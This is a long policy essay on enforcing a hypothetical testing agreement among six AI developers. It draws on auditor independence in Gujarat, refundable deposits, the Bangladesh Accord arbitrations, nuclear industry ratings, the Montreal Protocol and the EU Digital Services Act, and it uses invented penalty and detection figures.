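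Refusing payment solves only part of the problem. METR, for example, has generally declined payment from developers for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission to test an unreleased model. A developer can respond to an unwelcome report by offering less time or worse access for the next model, without breaking any contract. Brundage and colleagues describe test periods that rarely exceed a few weeks, severe limits on how many questions evaluators can send, and models that change halfway through an evaluation. These conditions can make an evaluator cautious even if nobody intended them as punishment.

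There are also few evaluators. At the start of 2026, probably only a few hundred people did this work full time at specialist non-profits and government institutes. Many other experts own shares in an AI company, sometimes because they used to work there, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in a developer from leading its audit, but would let them help if they disclose the stake. A stricter rule would prevent more conflicts of interest, but it might leave some audits without anyone who understands the system.

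Brundage and colleagues list several ways to keep developers from paying their auditors directly. They do not choose among them because there is so little evidence. They ask for research and some progress by the end of 2026.

- Insurers could pay. They lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they should want accurate audits. But an insurer's interest stops at the limit of its policy. If it covers $1 billion of damage, it has little reason to care whether a disaster would cost $10 billion or $100 billion.
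- A regulator could run a pool, as Gujarat's reform suggests. This would separate the auditor from the developer most completely, but it requires a law and a regulator that is itself hard to capture.
- Large customers, such as banks and hospitals, could pay for audits of the systems they buy. They would care about errors in those products and much less about a dangerous model that the developer uses only internally.
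- An industry levy could pay through an independent body. Even a small levy would support many more auditors than work in the field now.
- These methods could also be combined, for example with a levy for routine audits and insurers paying for extra checks.

The levy is the natural choice for the six developers because they already pay into a trustee's account. It stops each developer from paying its own auditor, but all six together could still choose a weak one. Each wants strict audits of its rivals, but they may all prefer that no report alarms governments or customers. The chemical companies in Responsible Care had a similar shared interest in looking safe. Gujarat's pool did not have this weakness because the researchers raised the money and had no reason to want lenient audits.

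That is a good reason to keep developers from choosing their auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an overseer for AI auditors modelled on the PCAOB, with many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. The overseer would set standards, have separate teams repeat some audits, and withdraw accreditation from auditors who fail. They also suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could control the overseer. That seems wise given the changes to the PCAOB's leadership and budget in 2025, although governments that disagree could leave seats empty.

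### New laws and voluntary access

In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a company that sells AI assurance complains that the White House Accord has no rules on conflicts of interest. Her example is an evaluator that reviews safety controls it helped design, a conflict that was part of the trouble at Andersen. The gap she describes is real, although her company would gain from rules that favour accredited firms.

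States have begun to regulate AI auditors. Illinois requires yearly audits, but developers choose and pay their own auditors. In September 2026 California enacted two more laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. The version of AB 1405 that legislators debated in 2025 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out any audit required by state law, and would have given the public a way to report misconduct. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to approve private organisations that would certify developers who volunteered, and to give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Legislators amended both bills heavily, so anyone relying on them should use the signed texts.

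A public register makes it possible to remove a bad auditor. Gujarat had that power from 1996, along with required qualifications and compulsory rotation, but its auditors still falsely passed 29 per cent of readings. Letting developers choose among several approved private certifiers could even make matters worse, because the most lenient might get the most business. The most important parts of the signed Californian laws are therefore those that settle who picks the auditor, who pays, and whether anybody repeats the work.

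The same applies to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to host. Embedding solves much of the access problem, but evaluators who work alongside a safety team for a year may come to see problems from the team's point of view, and a company that hosts them voluntarily can end the arrangement. These pledges will have proved their worth when an evaluator has published something damaging and is still embedded at the company three months later.

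A binding agreement could protect embedded evaluators better. The joint body would choose them and move them to another developer about every two years. A developer that wanted an evaluator removed would have to persuade a panel. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs, as they would at a company training frontier models.

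### What dishonest audits would cost the six developers

Suppose each developer in the invented agreement could choose its own auditor, and the auditors suppressed half of what they found. The yearly chance of catching a cheat would fall from 40 to 20 per cent, and the lowest penalty that deters cheating would rise from $5.3 billion to $11.1 billion. (It would be $10.5 billion if the auditors suppressed half of their false findings too.)

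The parties probably wouldn't know that this was happening, because suppressed findings make it look as if everyone is keeping the agreement. If the parties had set the penalty at $6.3 billion, thinking it a fifth higher than necessary, a developer would come out about $870 million a year ahead by cheating.

Under the old system in Gujarat, auditors hid about 65 per cent of the readings above the limit, so assuming that they suppress half is not extreme. Under the reformed system they hid about 14 per cent. The table applies both rates to the invented agreement and keeps false findings at 2 per cent.

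| Auditors | Findings suppressed | Yearly chance of catching a cheat | Lowest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully honest | None | 40% | $5.3 billion |
| Like Gujarat's after the reform | 14% | 34% | $6.2 billion |
| Chosen by developers, as assumed above | 50% | 20% | $11.1 billion |
| Like Gujarat's before the reform | 65% | 14% | $16.7 billion |

A smokestack is much easier to measure than an AI model, so these rates may not apply to AI audits. But the table shows how much a penalty schedule depends on the people who write the reports.

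The six developers could copy most of the Gujarat package. The joint body would keep a list of approved audit firms and draw one at random for each developer, leaving out any firm with a conflict of interest. With only a handful of qualified firms, each would audit the same developers again every few years, so they would still get to know each other, but a developer could not reward a lenient firm with more work. The trustee would pay auditors a fixed fee from the pool, and no auditor could sell consulting to any of the six.

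Back-checks need more adjustment because there are only six developers. Repeating one audit in five would mean repeating about one a year, which would leave five developers unchecked. It would be better to repeat a fifth of the individual tests and document reviews at every developer. An auditor who suppressed a single finding would then have a 20 per cent chance of exposure, and one who suppressed five would have a 67 per cent chance. If the repeated work cost as much as the original, it would add $36 million to the $200 million budget and raise the average fee from about $33 million to $39 million. A different firm should repeat the work and, given the leaks to KPMG, only the person who makes the random selection should know in advance what it will cover.

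An accuracy bonus is harder to transfer to AI audits. Two teams that measure emissions from the same chimney should get similar figures, but two honest teams attacking the same AI model may find different weaknesses because one had a better idea. The joint body could pay the bonus only for work with a repeatable answer, such as the cyberattack tests or a check that the logs are complete, and allow for chance differences. It should not pay for each violation found, because that would encourage false findings.

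A developer could still bribe an auditor, but if another firm back-checks the audit, the developer would have to bribe both firms without knowing which the second will be. Even without a conspiracy, an auditor who wants next year's contract may give a paying client the benefit of the doubt. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central pool removes much of the reason to do that.

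## Attach consequences that follow a bad finding

An auditor's report has no effect until somebody acts on it. In 1993 the inspectors' finding about North Korea went to the UN Security Council, whose members then had to decide how to respond and did very little. Once governments know who the violator is, they may be reluctant to punish it if it is an ally or a big customer.

If parties agree on a sanction before they know who will face it, nobody has to decide later whether a breach deserves punishment. Somebody must still establish whether the accused broke the agreement. The parties might take a deposit from every member, accept binding arbitration, tie insurance premiums to safety ratings, or shut violators out of a market.

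### Deposits

An agreement can require each party to pay a deposit in advance, which it loses if it breaks the rules. *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009) proposed this for climate treaties and other agreements where no government has authority over the parties. In the first stage, each party decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral holder. If any party refuses, the holder returns every deposit and there is no agreement. If all of them pay, the agreement moves to a second stage, in which each party gets its deposit back if it does what it promised and loses it otherwise.

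In the made-up treaty from earlier, cutting pollution costs a country 10, and each country's cut is worth 3 to every country. If ten countries all cut, each gains 20. A country that signs but does nothing while the other nine cut gains 27. If it then loses a deposit of 8, its gain falls to 19, which is less than it would have gained by cutting. In general, the deposit must exceed the gain from cheating, which here is 7.

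Paying the deposit is also safe. A country gets its money back if another refuses, and it completes the agreement and earns 20 if all the others pay. The argument weakens a little when the holder keeps a fee, as an earlier version of *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2007) showed. A country that expects a refusal then saves the fee by refusing too, so there are two stable outcomes, everybody paying and nobody paying.

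The main attraction is that the holder only has to refuse to give money back, which is much easier than collecting a fine from a sovereign state. Gerber and Wichardt would also make each party prove that it complied, whereas a court would normally make the accuser prove a breach. Similarly, under the invented clause on cyberattack tests, a missing log counts as a failed test.

Gerber and Wichardt's model assumes that the deposit holder can see who contributed. If the holder catches only half of the cheats, the deposit in the example must exceed 14. The parties also need enough money for both the deposit and the promised action. Gerber and Wichardt suggest breaking an expensive promise into yearly or monthly steps, with a small deposit that the parties pay and get back at each step. Shorter steps would help the six AI developers in the invented agreement less than it seems. A developer that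 cheats for three months gains only a quarter as much as one that cheats for a year, but the auditors also have only about a quarter of the chance of catching it.

Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested refundable deposits in a laboratory. Players chose whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit before deciding whether to contribute to a common good. If enough joined, those who kept their promise to contribute got their deposits back. If too few joined, everyone who had paid got their deposit back and contributions were voluntary. Groups achieved nearly all of the possible gain when the agreement required every player to join, but the deposits worked far less well and sometimes did harm when it required only some players to join.

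A likely reason is that a deposit deters members from cheating but doesn't stop outsiders from benefiting without paying, so each player hopes that others will join instead. Requiring all six developers to pay before the agreement takes effect would solve this problem among the six, but a seventh developer that was never asked to pay could still benefit for free.

Deposits may help even when they are too small to deter cheating. *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017) reports later experiments in which such deposits still helped players coordinate. The scheme also stayed highly effective when players were unsure how much the common good was worth. Perhaps players who see others put money down become more confident that the others mean to contribute. But a company that stands to gain $2 billion by cheating has a stronger temptation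 than a laboratory volunteer, so relying on a small deposit would be rash.

### Who holds the money, and who can give it away

In the hypothetical agreement, each developer deposits $5.3 billion, the lowest penalty that deters cheating at the assumed rates of detection and error. If the money earns one percentage point less on deposit than it would elsewhere, each developer loses $53 million a year, more than the average audit fee of about $39 million. That cost would reduce the yearly value of membership to about $418 million, and the highest penalty an honest developer would accept to about $21 billion.

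One percentage point may be far too low for a company that is short of cash and growing fast. If it could earn ten points more by building data centres, the deposit would cost it $530 million a year, which is more than membership is worth, and it would stay out. A developer could instead provide a standby letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay when it receives a specified document, whatever the developer says about the dispute. The bank charges a fee and usually wants security. A large, profitable developer could probably get one cheaply, but the smallest of the six, which spends $15 billion a year, might not get one at all.

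The holder should be a bank or trust company with no stake in AI, in a country whose courts reliably enforce trusts. It could keep the deposits in short-term government bonds and pay the interest to the developers. It should be required to pay when it receives a signed decision from a forfeiture panel and to ignore every other instruction, even one from all the developers' chief executives. The panel might have three members, whom the joint body appoints before anyone is accused. Neither the auditors nor the developers should have a vote.

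Governments have used a similar arrangement. Under the Algiers Accords of 1981, which ended the hostage crisis between Iran and the United States, $1 billion of frozen Iranian money went into a security account at a Dutch bank. A tribunal in The Hague heard American claims against Iran, and the account paid the awards, which came to more than $2 billion. Iran had promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. It stopped after about a decade, and in 2000 the tribunal ruled that Iran had broken its promise. The account paid claims even though the two governments were enemies, but refilling it depended on Iran's willingness, so a deposit should be large enough at the start that it doesn't need refilling.

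### Binding arbitration in Bangladesh's garment factories

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a five-year agreement to make the factories safe. It started with 40 brands and had 220 by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

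Unlike most company pledges, the Bangladesh Accord was a contract, and *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020) describes its main duties. Each brand had to make its suppliers accept inspections and carry out the repairs that an independent Safety Inspector ordered. It also had to agree on prices that let the factories pay for those repairs. Each brand helped fund the inspections, contributing up to $500,000 a year under a formula. A factory that refused to make repairs lost its orders from all the signatories, and a brand that didn't meet its own duties could be taken to arbitration.

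A committee of brands and unions, with a chair from the International Labour Organization, heard disputes first. Either side could then appeal to arbitrators, and the courts of the brand's home country would enforce their decision. Most trading nations have signed the New York Convention, a treaty that requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, so a brand could not escape an award by keeping its money abroad.

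The factories made many of the repairs. Under the first Bangladesh Accord, 81 per cent of the hazards found in initial inspections had been reported fixed by factories or confirmed fixed by inspectors, according to a progress report summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*. Only 107 factories had finished everything on their first list. The RMG Sustainability Council, which later took over the inspections, had counted 156,325 hazards at 1,773 factories by June 2026. Inspectors had confirmed repairs for 81 per cent of them, leaving about 30,000 without a confirmed repair, according to the council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). Inspectors found nearly two-fifths of all the hazards only on follow-up visits, so a single inspection would have missed many of them or taken place before they arose.

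It is harder to tell whether the threat of arbitration produced the repairs. A rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, consisted mostly of North American companies and gave unions no comparable right to take a brand to arbitration. Just Style reports that the Alliance finished with 93 per cent of its repairs done, while factories outside both schemes, which the government supervised, had completed 48 per cent by July 2021. Those factories were often smaller and had fewer foreign customers, so the comparison is rough. But the two schemes that did well both threatened factories with the loss of large orders, which suggests that this threat contributed more to the repairs than arbitration did.

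Arbitration did make two brands pay. In July and October 2016, the global unions IndustriALL and UNI brought cases against them for failing to make suppliers complete repairs on time and for not helping to make the repairs affordable. Both brands denied the claims. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), the first brand settled in December 2017 and the second in January 2018, two months before the main hearing. IndustriALL reported that the second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund. The repair money comes to about $13,000 a factory at most, probably a small part of what a proper sprinkler system costs.

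The cases took two years from the first claim to the closing order, partly because the arbitration clause was badly drafted. Levine and Ambast point out that it did not say who would appoint the presiding arbitrator if the two sides disagreed, where the case would legally take place or which country's law applied. It also cited a model law, written for governments to adopt, where it needed a set of procedural rules. The parties agreed on most of these points, but a brand that wanted to delay could have argued about each one. The 2018 version of the agreement fixed these problems.

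The brands also wanted the whole case kept secret. The arbitrators decided to publish basic facts and redacted orders but withhold the brands' names, because the agreement protected information about individual companies. Customers therefore never learned which brands had settled, and the settlements did little harm to their reputations.

The Bangladeshi authorities made the original inspectorate leave, and the new RMG Sustainability Council took over in June 2020. The Daily Star noted that the council could not legally force brands to stop buying from a factory that made no progress. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Unfinished Business* (April 2021) listed 12 leading brands that were each still buying from dozens of factories without fire alarms, sprinklers or adequate exits. In December 2021, more than 1,000 of the council's 1,682 factories were behind schedule, according to its *Quarterly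 Aggregate Report* (2021). The brands and unions have since signed new binding agreements, but the council still runs the inspections. The six developers should expect the same trouble if a host government turns against their auditors.

### Safety ratings that change an insurance premium

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends about two weeks at each plant and rates it from 1 (best) to 5. The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes the rating into account when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs the operator money without a trial or a vote.

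The operators also have a direct financial reason to care about accidents at each other's plants. Under federal law, if damage from an accident exceeds the responsible plant's own insurance, the owners of all the country's reactors share the next layer of the cost, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

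The premium is probably the weaker part of the system. A large reactor produces about $1 million of electricity a day, so a few days' closure can cost more than a higher premium. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before federal regulators closed it in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. Early in 1988 the institute told the owner's board that the company's managers were not capable of doing the job, and the two top executives soon left. The institute also holds a private meeting where chief executives see how their plants compare with everyone else's, in front of the people whose opinion they value most.

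Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by the 2000s. Regulators became stricter over the same period, so the institute can't claim all the credit. And in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, damage that neither the institute's reviewers nor federal inspectors had noticed.

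All this depends on secrecy. Operators tell the institute about mistakes because it does not publish its reports or ratings. When a campaign group sued for copies that the institute had given to the federal regulator, an appeals court ruled in 1992 that the regulator could withhold them, so people who live near a plant cannot find out its rating. AEF-1, the standard for AI evaluators, is instead based on the idea that outsiders should learn what the evaluator did and found. The developers could keep staff interviews and reports of near misses confidential and still publish every finding of a breach.

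An insurer can price the risk of carelessness better than the risk of concealed cheating. It has records of ordinary accidents, and a safer plant is cheaper to insure whether or not anyone intended to break a rule. Insurers have few past AI losses on which to base premiums. Even a $20 million difference in premiums would matter little to a developer that expects to gain $2 billion by skipping tests, so the insurance would have to supplement the deposit.

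### Shutting violators and outsiders out of a market

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later stopped exporting to them. They also banned imports of non-members' products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member that could show it already met the treaty's limits could be exempted from these restrictions.

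As more countries joined, the market open to non-members shrank. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. Barrett credits the trade restrictions with much of this. The threat was believable because carrying it out cost members little, since they were giving up the chemicals anyway and their own manufacturers had substitutes to sell. But richer members also paid developing countries more than $4 billion to change their factories, and the substitutes were cheaper than many had feared. It is unclear how many countries would have joined for the money alone.

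The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions close the loophole that Canada used to leave Kyoto. A country can leave the protocol on a year's notice, but the restrictions then apply to it as a non-member, and it loses the restricted trade with members. Laboratory evidence supports enforcing both participation and compliance. In the experiments in *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?*, punishing members who broke their promises improved compliance significantly when staying out also had a cost, but did not improve it when people could stay out freely.

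The Financial Action Task Force, a body of about 40 members that sets rules against money laundering, relies on banks to exclude countries that fall short. Its reviewers assess a country's laws and how well they work. A country with serious failings gets time to improve. If it does not improve enough, the task force puts it on a public "grey list" with an action plan and deadlines, and removes it after a visit confirms the reforms. The grey list requires no sanctions, but banks and investors treat a listed country as riskier, ask more questions and sometimes take their business elsewhere.

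In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 to estimate the effect of gray-listing. They found that it reduced the money flowing into a country by an estimated average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, or $7.6 billion a year for a country with a $100 billion economy. That is a very large effect, and some of it may have other causes, since a country with weak financial controls often has other problems that put investors off. Their statistical method selects relevant differences between countries from a long list and adjusts for them, but it cannot adjust for differences that nobody measured.

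The grey list can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Banks sometimes cut off charities and families sending money home because checking each transfer costs more than the transfer earns. In 2024 the task force changed its criteria to focus on richer countries and larger financial systems, partly to spare the poorest countries.

Exclusion would be a suitable penalty for the six developers if large customers took part. Governments and banks could agree to buy frontier models only from members in good standing, and the joint body would publish a list of those members every month. The developers should not organise the boycott themselves, because competition authorities may treat an agreement among rivals to shut out another company as illegal. A government buying AI for its own offices can usually set safety conditions much more freely.

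### Appeals and smaller penalties

An appeal has to be quick, or the violator keeps the benefit of its breach while the appeal is pending. In the invented agreement, a finding immediately freezes the deposit and stops the release of the model concerned. The developer has 30 days to appeal, and the panel has 90 days to decide, during which a second team repeats the disputed test. If the developer wins, it gets its deposit back and compensation for the delay from the joint body's reserve. The auditors' pay should not depend on the result, or they would avoid difficult findings.

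The panel must also have enough members to hear a case when a dispute arises. Since December 2019, the World Trade Organization's appeals body has had too few judges to do so because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses a dispute can now keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that no one can hear. The six developers could let an outside institution, such as the Permanent Court of Arbitration, fill any seat that stays vacant for 30 days.

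Taking $5.3 billion for every lapse would be absurd, and a panel would look for reasons not to. Ostrom found that long-lasting arrangements for sharing water or pasture usually began with a small penalty and increased it for repeated or serious breaches. A first offence in an irrigation system is often an honest mistake or an act of desperation, and the neighbours will soon notice another. A hidden training run is different, because a small fine for the first one would in effect give each developer one cheap chance to cheat.

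The penalty can be lower where a breach is easy to detect, because it doesn't have to offset a high chance of getting away with it. The table shows one possible scale, with invented figures.

| Breach | Gain to the developer | Chance of discovery | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports a lost log within a week | None | Certain | It repeats the test at its own expense before release |
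| Developer openly releases a model two weeks before finishing the test | $100 million | Nearly certain | It forfeits $200 million and withdraws the model until it passes |
| Developer skips the test and hides it | $2 billion a year | 40% a year | It forfeits $5.3 billion |
| Developer hides a second breach within five years | $2 billion a year | 40% a year | It forfeits the refilled deposit and loses its membership |

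In 1995 Russia told the other members of the Montreal Protocol that it could not stop making the banned chemicals on time. They restricted its exports of the chemicals and tied financial help to a schedule for closing the plants. Russia ended production in 2000, about five years late. Expelling Russia would not have protected the ozone layer, because its factories would have kept running.

### Leaving the agreement

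If a developer can resign and take back its deposit before the auditors report, it can escape every other sanction. A departing developer should therefore give 12 months' notice and remain subject to audits during that time, and the trustee should keep the deposit for two more years. If the auditors have the same 40 per cent chance in each of the three years of finding a breach from the developer's last year of membership, they have a 78 per cent chance of finding it overall. The developer's expected loss is then about $4.2 billion, twice the gain from cheating.

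This works only if the auditors can read the stored logs after the developer has left. The invented clause requires developers to keep logs for five years, which is long enough. An honest developer that leaves also pays about $106 million for the two extra years of delay.

Making members forfeit the whole deposit if they leave for any reason would discourage leaving, but it would also discourage joining, because nobody can know what AI competition will look like in three years. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because rivals might carry on without it, and the six developers would have the same worry about an outsider. The agreement could therefore let members leave on 60 days' notice if the panel finds that an outsider has released a comparable model without the tests. The trustee would still hold the deposit for two years, to cover anything they did before they left.

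### Can coercion drive out willing cooperation?

The law professors Robert Scott and Paul Stephan think negotiators can rely too much on formal enforcement. Companies and states often cooperate because they deal with each other repeatedly, care about their reputations and prefer to return fair treatment. *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* argues that adding courts and binding arbitration to an agreement can sometimes weaken these motives, in which case the best design would limit coercion or leave it out. Scott and Stephan do not claim that coercion always backfires, and *The Limits of Leviathan* (Scott and Stephan 2006) tries to identify where formal enforcement is promising and where it isn't.

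Two mechanisms could produce this effect. People who like to return a favour may become less generous when they face a penalty for failing to. And if everybody has to comply, nobody can show goodwill by complying voluntarily. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled at those six and stayed high after the fine ended. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price. In *Do incentive contracts crowd out voluntary cooperation?*, Fehr and Gächter (2001) found in experiments that contracts with incentives reduced voluntary cooperation so much that they produced less in total than contracts without them. The players who offered the contracts still preferred those with incentives, because they kept a larger share of the smaller total.

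In a review of Scott and Stephan's book, the law professor Eric Posner (2007) called the psychological evidence rather thin and doubted that it carries over from ordinary social life to relations between states. A ministry does not feel insulted as a parent does, although its officials might. Posner added that Scott and Stephan had only sketched the signalling argument and offered little evidence for it.

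The cases give mixed support to the idea that coercion drives out goodwill. The Bangladesh Accord was legally binding from the start, and the number of brands in it grew more than fivefold in about two years. The Montreal Protocol had trade restrictions from the start, and its members kept adding chemicals to its list. If coercion drove out goodwill in either case, other effects outweighed it. The small deposits in Cherry and McEvoy's experiments seem to have encouraged cooperation, perhaps because players chose to pay them. *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate* describes earlier research that found people more cooperative when they accept a group's rules and how the group chose them.

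Scott and Stephan's argument best fits the nuclear institute, because its reviewers depend on operators to admit mistakes, and operators would probably admit fewer if each admission could lead to a lawsuit. The grey list may do similar damage, since a government that wants to get off it has a reason to pass the laws on its action plan and worry less about applying them. For the six developers, it makes sense to exempt voluntary reports of near misses from penalties and to make the penalty for concealed cheating large. A small fine for cheating could be worse than none if a developer treated it as the price of skipping a test.

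### Why a powerful state may defy every device

All four devices need someone able and willing to impose a loss on the violator. A court usually has the power to do this to a company, but when the violator is a large state, the other parties may lack that power, or may find that using it hurts them as much as the violator.

A powerful government may refuse to put money where it cannot get it back. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves in 2022, so every finance ministry knows that assets held abroad can be frozen. International tribunals and courts also cannot enforce their own rulings. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States for supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution that called for compliance. In 2016 a tribunal in The Hague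 rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and China declared the award void. Insurance has little effect on a government that can pay for its own losses.

Exclusion is the most promising penalty against a state, but it works best on small ones. The Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023. Ukraine asked it to blacklist Russia as well, but the members decide by consensus and had not agreed by the end of 2025. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected new emissions of a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, and a year later another study traced much of the increase to eastern China. The protocol's members did not cut off trade with China, their largest producer, but China's own authorities cracked down and the emissions soon fell.

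An agreement among companies doesn't avoid this problem, because a government can order its developer to keep auditors out or to train a secret model. If such an order excused a developer from the agreement, a developer could ask a friendly government to issue one. Without that exception, an honest developer could lose $5.3 billion for obeying the law. The least bad answer may be to suspend the developer's membership and obligations, tell the other five developers at once, and leave the deposit with the trustee until auditors have checked the period before the order. The other developers and their governments would then at least know that they could no longer rely on the suspended developer's restraint.

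## Assemble and test an agreement among AI developers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already combines a levy, outside audits and fines. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to identify and reduce risks such as scams, illegal goods and harm to children. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these companies and charges them for the supervision. They must also hire an outside auditor to audit them every year, and the Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

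### How the Digital Services Act works in practice

The Commission divides its yearly supervision costs among the platforms mainly by their number of users, and charges no platform more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income. A platform that made a loss pays nothing (Insurance Journal, 2025), and Meta complained that this leaves profitable companies with too large a share. This rule would work badly for AI, because a frontier developer can spend tens of billions of dollars in a year when it makes a loss. The six developers in the invented agreement pay a levy on spending instead.

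Meta and TikTok challenged their fees in court, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set those fees for 2023 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). The Commission had set out its method for counting users in decisions addressed to individual companies. The court held that the Commission should have used a delegated act, a general regulation that the European Parliament and the member governments can block.

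The companies won only a limited victory. According to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025), the judges found nothing wrong with the obligation to pay. They also kept the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, so that the Commission could correct the method and issue new decisions. Without an appeal, that period would have run until about November 2026. Meta still expected a bill of €11 million for 2024. The six developers could similarly agree that a dispute over the formula never suspends payment.

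The yearly audits are the weakest part of the DSA, because each platform chooses and pays its own auditor. The law bars fees that depend on the result, limits consulting for the same client and requires a new auditor after ten years. Gujarat required a new auditor after three years, and its auditors still falsified readings. The legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in 2021, before the DSA became law, that platforms could capture their auditors.

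Auditors also had few specific standards to test against. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* cites the duty to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective measures", a phrase about as vague as "robust internal controls". In the first reports, published in late 2024, auditors had to devise many of their own benchmarks, and some gave no opinion on matters the Commission was already investigating. The audits still have some use, because they produced negative as well as positive findings, and a platform has a month to explain what it will do about the auditor's recommendations.

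The Commission has fined three companies so far. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) lists fines of €120 million for X in December 2025, €200 million for the online marketplace Temu in May 2026 and €550 million for AliExpress, another marketplace, that July. Investigators had found counterfeits and unsafe toys still on sale at AliExpress after they were flagged. AliExpress called the fine "disproportionate" and said it had made significant improvements (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*).

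All three fines came from the Commission's own investigations, which the levy helps pay for. This somewhat supports giving the joint body its own auditors. The Commission also follows up after a fine. In October 2026 it accepted Temu's plan to correct some of its violations. Fakti's *EC* reports that Temu has four months to carry out the plan and must submit to an outside audit of the results. The Commission has since made a second preliminary finding against Temu, over weak checks on product safety.

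Critics complain that the Commission is too slow. By 3 December 2026 it had made 20 preliminary findings of breach but had fined only those three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Commission replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines. That week it closed one case against Meta in return for concessions. *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) reported that the Commission also accused Meta of doing too little about scam advertisements, in a case opened in April 2024. Two years and eight months without a final decision may be tolerable for advertisements, but an AI developer could release several generations of models in that time. The invented agreement allows 120 days for an appeal and stops the release in the meantime.

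### The invented agreement in one table

The six developers' agreement now has all its parts. Every figure is invented.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Commitment | Test every model capable of serious cyberattacks in the 30 days before release or internal use. With safeguards on, no more than 2% of attempts may succeed |
| Detection probability | 40% a year for a developer that cheats, with a 2% chance of a false finding against an honest one |
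| Penalty | $5.3 billion for a concealed breach, less for open or minor ones |
| Budget | $236 million a year including back-checks, from a levy on spending. No developer pays more than a quarter |
| Auditor assignment | The joint body draws a firm at random and the trustee pays it. Another firm repeats a fifth of the work |
| Deposit | $5.3 billion from each developer. The trustee pays it out only on the panel's decision and keeps it for two years after a developer leaves |

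An honest member is about $313 million a year better off inside the agreement than outside, after subtracting its fee, the cost of tying up its deposit and its average loss from mistaken penalties. The agreement can survive only shocks that cost the member no more than that.

### A bigger prize, or auditors who miss more

Suppose a breach becomes worth $20 billion a year because the next model may determine which developer dominates the market. The penalty would then have to be about $53 billion. Even if a deposit of that size lost only one percentage point of return, it would cost each developer about $530 million a year, more than membership is worth. The smallest of the six developers spends only $15 billion a year and could not raise the deposit.

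The parties could instead reduce the gain from cheating. If the joint body audits every member every year, it catches 80 per cent of cheats. If those caught must also withdraw the model and hand over what it earned, a cheat keeps the $20 billion only one time in five, or $4 billion on average. The original $5.3 billion penalty is then enough to deter cheating. Mistaken penalties would cost an honest developer about $210 million a year instead of $105 million, but membership would still be worth having.

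This repair assumes that withdrawing the model takes back everything the developer gained by cheating. By then the developer may have used the model to build its successor, or won customers who will not switch again. If the developer keeps half the gain, the necessary penalty is about $16 billion, and honest developers would do better to leave the agreement. No schedule of fines can fix that, so the parties would have to detect the breach before the model was in use.

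A fall in the detection rate is harder to notice. If the yearly chance of catching a cheat drops from 40 to 10 per cent, deterring cheating for even a $2 billion gain requires a $25 billion penalty. Honest developers would then lose an average of $500 million a year to mistaken penalties, which is again more than membership is worth.

The joint body could measure its own detection rate by planting violations. With one manager's help, it might hide a fake untested model at a developer and see whether the auditors find it. When American officials tested airport security this way in 2015, their undercover teams reportedly got fake weapons and explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. A few planted violations would give only a rough estimate, but that would be better than assuming the detection rate is still 40 per cent.

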